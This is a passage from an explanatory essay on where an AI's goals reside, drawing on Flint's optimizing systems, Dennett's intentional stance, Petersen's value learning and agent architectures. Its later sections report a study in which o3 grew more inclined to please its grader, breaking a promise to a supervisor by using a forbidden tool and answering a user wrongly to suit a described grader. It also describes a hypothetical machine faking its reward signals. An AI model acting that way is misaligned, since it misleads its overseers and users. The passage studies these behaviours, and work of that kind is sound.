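random exploration + s(N − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here N is the average of the neighbours' values, M is the assistant's picture of the user's values, and E is the set of values that best fits present circumstances. The weights s, α and w set the strength of each pull. Since M is built from the user's past, the assistant holds the user back when circumstances change. For a single user and a steadily drifting E, the user trails behind by

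(α + λ) / (λw) × the drift per step

where λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20, and with a faster assistant (λ = 0.5) it would be 24. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an adaptive assistant that loosens its pull when the user falls behind.

The model takes Flint's idea to an extreme. If E stays still and we ignore the neighbours and the random exploration, every user ends up at E, whatever they valued at the start. The destination then lies entirely outside the person. But this follows from the assumption that people adapt to E, so it is not evidence that real people do. The adaptive assistant also needs the user's distance from E, so someone must already know which values fit the circumstances. Flint's builder hoped to learn something like that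 from the AI.

### Whether there is anything bigger to align with

Flint suggests that people and AI work together to align the intentions of both with "something that is bigger than either of us". A commenter agreed that an AI should understand that intentions change, but didn't see why there must be something bigger for them to align with. Flint answered that by "bigger" he meant prior to our intentions, or the cause of them. He thought it would be a mistake to extract someone's intentions at one moment and treat them as fixed forever, so he would rather base an AI on whatever generates the whole trajectory of those intentions.

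This explains the word but leaves a gap in the argument. The causes of our intentions include advertising, addiction and accident, and we don't usually want to align ourselves with those. To get from what causes our intentions to what is good, Flint needs the premise he found behind corrigibility, that people's intentions tend to improve over time. Another commenter said it is hard even to discuss alignment without naming something to align with, and Flint agreed that explicit language for it is difficult to find.

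Another exchange, under the later essay, concerned the problem of the criterion, an old puzzle in philosophy. We need a standard to tell good answers from bad ones, but to choose a standard we seem to need to know already which answers are good. Flint doubted that coherent extrapolated volition, HCH or debate could easily sidestep this problem. The commenter replied that the designers of these methods have already chosen a response, perhaps without realizing it, which is to let humans figure it out. In the commenter's view, every method relies on humans in this way because humans build the AI and make the decisions, and the only difference is how deliberately they do so.

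Yudkowsky says that an AI has to start from people's present judgment and let that judgment improve in steps, rather than begin by asking how they would define wisdom if they were wiser. When people worry that humanity is too nasty to extrapolate, he answers that their ability to recoil from a nasty outcome "exists in you, in your mind and brain". He may well be right about where that ability is. But a judge can have every standard she needs in her head and still be unable to decide a case until she hears the evidence, and some cases may lead her to revise those standards.

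## Where the goal sits in a system that pursues one

Flint's question about location is easier to study in systems simpler than a person. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), published a year before his essay on intentions, he described what it takes for a physical system to pursue a goal. "Where are intentions to be found?" does not connect its question to that work, so any conclusions about where goals are that draw on the earlier work are inferences, not claims Flint made.

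### Optimizing systems

Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so for a house under construction it includes the bricks, the blueprint, the builders and their food. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it.

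One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. The program holds an estimate x, and at every step it replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Each step moves the estimate x slightly downhill on the function (x² − 2)². From x = 1, the first step gives 1.004, and x rises slowly to 1.41421… If someone overwrites x with 3 halfway through, the next step gives 2.916, and the program returns to the same answer.

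Flint makes the basin too large by including every number the computer can store. Starting from −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two, and starting from 100, it jumps to about −3,900 and then moves much further away. But he also says that every basin has an edge, and that a system "dies" when it crosses that edge.

Many systems don't qualify. If we nudge one of the balls rolling around a billiard table, the balls come to rest in different positions. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't bring back a molecule that gets out.

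### A ball, a robot and a tree

Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness, duality, and retargetability. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how far we can divide the system into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can make the system optimize for a different target.

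| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball rolling in a valley | Recovers from a push, but stops working if the ball becomes a cube | No part steers the rest | No microscopic change will generally do it |
| Robot moving a vase | Copes with many changes to the vase and the room, but a tiny fault in the robot can disable it | The robot acts on the vase | A few altered memory cells give a new destination |
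| Tree | Regrows after losing branches, or even its whole trunk | No division into engine and object | Needs a genetic change in all the tree's cells at once |

Adding a robot to the ball's valley makes the system more robust to obstacles but more vulnerable to changes in the robot's code. If a barrier blocks the ball, a capable robot can lift it over. Flipping a sign in the code could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

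The tree has nothing comparable to the robot. Natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it isn't part of the patch of ground where the tree grows. DNA is a more plausible candidate, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life. But altering the copy in one cell makes little difference to the tree, and a strand of DNA can do nothing without the cell around it and the roots and leaves that supply the cell.

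A tree shows that a system can reliably reach a target that isn't written down in any one place. Someone might object that the tree isn't really optimizing, because it doesn't intend anything. Flint replies that we expect "a centralized mind with centralized intentions" only because we believe we have one ourselves. He says that most optimizing systems have no such mind, and that our own minds are much less centralized than we think. He gives no evidence for the claim about our minds, but the point about the tree doesn't depend on it.

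### What redirects a system and what keeps it going

Flint says it would be incorrect to treat the robot's few memory cells as the "true" engine of optimization, even though its destination depends on them and its goal therefore seems to be inside it. His reason is that the cells can't move anything without the rest of the machine.

These two observations are compatible. A small change to the cells can redirect the robot, but to pursue any target at all, the robot also needs its processor, motors, battery and a floor to drive on.

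Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system. He says that asking whether the liver is doing the optimizing makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

Flint would drop the same question about the memory cells. But a liver and a memory cell are very different to someone who wants to know what a system is aiming for. Damage to the liver stops its owner from earning, but no small change to it would make the owner work just as skilfully at becoming poor. Flint comes close to this point when he says that changes that redirect a system without weakening it may indicate something like an agent.

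Even so, the memory cells don't settle where the vase will go. Suppose they determine which of two mats the robot puts it on, and one mat lies by the window and the other by the door:

| | Red mat by the window | Red mat by the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory set to red | Vase goes to the window | Vase goes to the door |
| Memory set to blue | Vase goes to the door | Vase goes to the window |

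Swapping the mats changes where the vase ends up, just as changing the memory does. If all four cases are equally likely, knowing only the memory or only the arrangement of the mats doesn't help predict the outcome. The same is true of the two numbers that identify the best policy only when added together.

We still have a reason to say that the robot's goal is in the robot. If we move the robot to another house with a red mat, it will look for the mat there. If we move a ball to another valley, it rolls to the bottom of that valley, because the valley determines its target.

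A critical review of Flint's 2020 essay argues that its definition adds little to the standard idea of an attractor and leaves out learning, which is essential to agents. An agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If the definition doesn't require this ability, the reviewer argues, the study of AI risk would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions. The reviewer is right that this ability matters for AI. It also matters for locating the goal, because the more varied the places in which a system can reach its target, the more of the explanation must lie in what it carries from place to place.

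If a person is like the robot, an AI might well find the person's current intentions in the head, as Flint thinks plausible. The rainforest in his later essay looks more like the tree, so there may be no single part of it to read. We can learn where the robot will try to take the vase by reading its memory, but Flint's builder wants to know where the vase ought to go.

### Whether we have to draw a boundary first

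Flint prefers to ask about whole systems. In an online thread on how to define the alignment of an AI's intentions, one participant argued that we can't avoid marking off a part. Ideally we would ask what the whole universe is optimizing for, the participant said, but that is too hard to answer, so in practice we pretend that parts of it are isolated. The participant's example was a mesa-objective, the goal that a trained AI system itself ends up pursuing. Without a boundary, we can't say what the mesa-objective belongs to.

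The other participant replied that boundaries exist only in our maps of the world, and that anyone who tries to separate "me" from "everything else" will struggle. The first participant agreed about the maps but pointed out that we are already using one when we try to define anything, and that people often make progress through a series of rough maps.

The first participant has the better argument, and Flint's method supports it. To analyse the tree, he seals off a block of soil and air 100 metres each way. That is a boundary too, though it doesn't separate an agent from its environment.

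Flint mainly disagrees with people who always draw the boundary around an agent. In a short essay on the agent model, he accepts that it works very well, and that we can predict much of what happens on Earth by attending to eight billion humans. But he worries that this success makes people forget it is a model, like an engineer who forgets that a real refrigerator is not an ideal heat pump. People who think they are fundamentally agents may then build AI systems that really are. He suggests switching between several views of the same thing and asks what a good second one would be. Optimizing systems seem an obvious candidate.

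Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary is only one of four choices an observer has to make. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each condition depends on how we look:

- A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the world. The physicist Niels Bohr used this example.
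- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in our causal model.
- A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, unless we adopt some principle that rules out such goals.
- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues overstate their case when they call these choices arbitrary, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof. Once we decide to track the temperature of a room, it is a matter of fact whether the room returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. A working thermostat will bring it back and a heater stuck on one setting won't, however we describe them.

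### The intentional stance

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, to take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, explains that on this view there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. How well the stance predicts the system for a given observer is still an objective fact. Martians who could calculate our every move from the laws of physics might have no use for the idea that we are agents.

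Flint endorsed the view in his review of jbkjr's post, and thought it most powerful when we apply it to ourselves. On his reading, it is neither true that we really are agents nor true that we really aren't.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, mostly agreed but thought the stance insufficient for alignment. People who argue that AI is dangerous predict that a system will do something new and catastrophic after its release. Treating the system as an agent may have predicted everything it has done so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction, so we need a reason to trust the prediction in one that does. Shah suggested looking at how the system works inside, at empirical trends, or at what kinds of solution its training favours. jbkjr answered that we can require our picture of a system's beliefs and desires to stay accurate in new situations, which takes further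 assumptions about its inner workings, and Shah agreed. Flint called the objection "very good" and asked what we should do about AI risk if agency depends on the observer.

Shah's objection is a good reason to keep asking where a goal is, even for someone who thinks "agent" is just a useful description. The resident's walk to the kitchen fitted several rewards. Similarly, if we have watched the robot in only one room, we can't tell whether it takes vases to the red mat or to the window, so it would help to look inside the robot.

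### Reading values from a machine's structure

Looking inside may not be enough either. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) treats as unsolved the problem of how a system's physical or computational structure determines what it values. Petersen uses a well-known example from philosophy, in which a frog snaps up a small dark metal ball that passes in front of it. The frog's brain could have been representing a fly, an insect, food, a small dark moving thing or a spot on the retina, and its wiring is the same in every case. The frog made a mistake if its brain represented a fly, but not if it represented a small dark moving thing.

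The same problem affects goals. Suppose a machine gets a reward whenever its camera shows a large pile of paperclips. We could say that it aims at paperclips or at pictures of paperclips. The difference matters once the machine is clever enough to tape a photograph over its lens. Likewise, the cells in our robot might stand for the red mat or for whatever looks red to its camera.

Like Dennett, Petersen doubts there is always one right answer about what a system's goal is, but he thinks richer connections to the world reduce the number of plausible answers. A frog that moves to another pond when it keeps catching metal balls is more plausibly after flies. He suggests giving a machine several simple rewards at once, so that the paperclip-maker would need the feel of wire and the sound of falling clips as well as the sight of them. A real pile of paperclips could produce all these signals together.

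This would make cheating harder, but a capable enough machine could fake every signal. Petersen recognises this danger because evolution gave humans several rewards that together favour reproduction, and we have found ways to enjoy them without reproducing. His proposal also means that nobody could work out the machine's values from its circuits alone, because those values depend partly on what the circuits connect to.

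### Weights, prompts and tools

Applying this to current AI extends Flint's ideas. A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they usually stay fixed while people use the model. When the model works as an agent, it also has a prompt, a memory, tools and software that runs them.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such an agent divides the work between a model and separate software. The model produces text, including requests to use a tool. The software carries out each request if the rules permit and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. It often also controls what goes into memory and when the agent retries or stops. The "cut" is the boundary between the model and this software. Brains have no such boundary, since the circuits that predict are closely tied to those that control movement and memory.

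A user can redirect an agent like this by changing a few words in the prompt, for example from "book the flight" to "cancel the flight". The goal is therefore in the prompt by the test of small changes. But the prompt has this effect only because training produced weights that make the model follow instructions. Changing the weights instead could produce an agent that cancels flights whenever someone asks it to book them.

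*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also reports that seemingly superficial changes to the prompt's format or the memory can greatly change an agent's behaviour, but this doesn't show that those parts contain its goal. If a new format only makes the agent fail more often, the format is like the liver, something the agent needs in order to pursue whatever goal it has.

The division can also shift. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long tasks with tools, so the weights start to control when to stop, which tool to use and how to recover from a mistake. The paper predicts that this trend will continue unless someone deliberately resists it. If it does, outsiders would have fewer settings to inspect or change.

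### A disposition to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much like the swap of the two mats. The researchers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers, instead of doing what its users or developers intend. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

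The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain feature f in computer code and that another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

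how often the first copy's code has f − how often the second copy's code has f

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's supposed preference, whatever that preference is. The experiment includes a second party because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing and adopt f to please them. The researchers kept the claims out of the prompt because a model may disbelieve claims it reads there or realize it is being tested.

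They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The features were stylistic, such as single or double quotation marks. The gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

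| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Under the second belief, the late version kept its word 91% of the time, and someone who saw only that behaviour might well call it honest. Its behaviour under the first belief suggests that much of this honesty depended on what it thought would earn a reward.

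So the late version seems to have a fairly stable disposition to side with the grader, and what it aims for in a given task depends on what it believes the grader wants. Both the disposition and the beliefs were in the weights, because further training on documents had instilled the beliefs. Another example from the same study comes closer to placing the belief outside the weights. A user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

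To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the party each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. In a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But the evidence that the tendency grows with training comes from a single run, and the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The measure also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else.

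Petersen repeats an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's only goal is to realize whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine keeps this goal even as its guesses about the envelope's contents change. People can have goals of this form too, and a villager in Flint's rainforest who wants whatever is good for the forest may be an example. An AI that examined the villager's brain could find that wish and the villager's beliefs about what would fulfil it, but those beliefs might be wrong.
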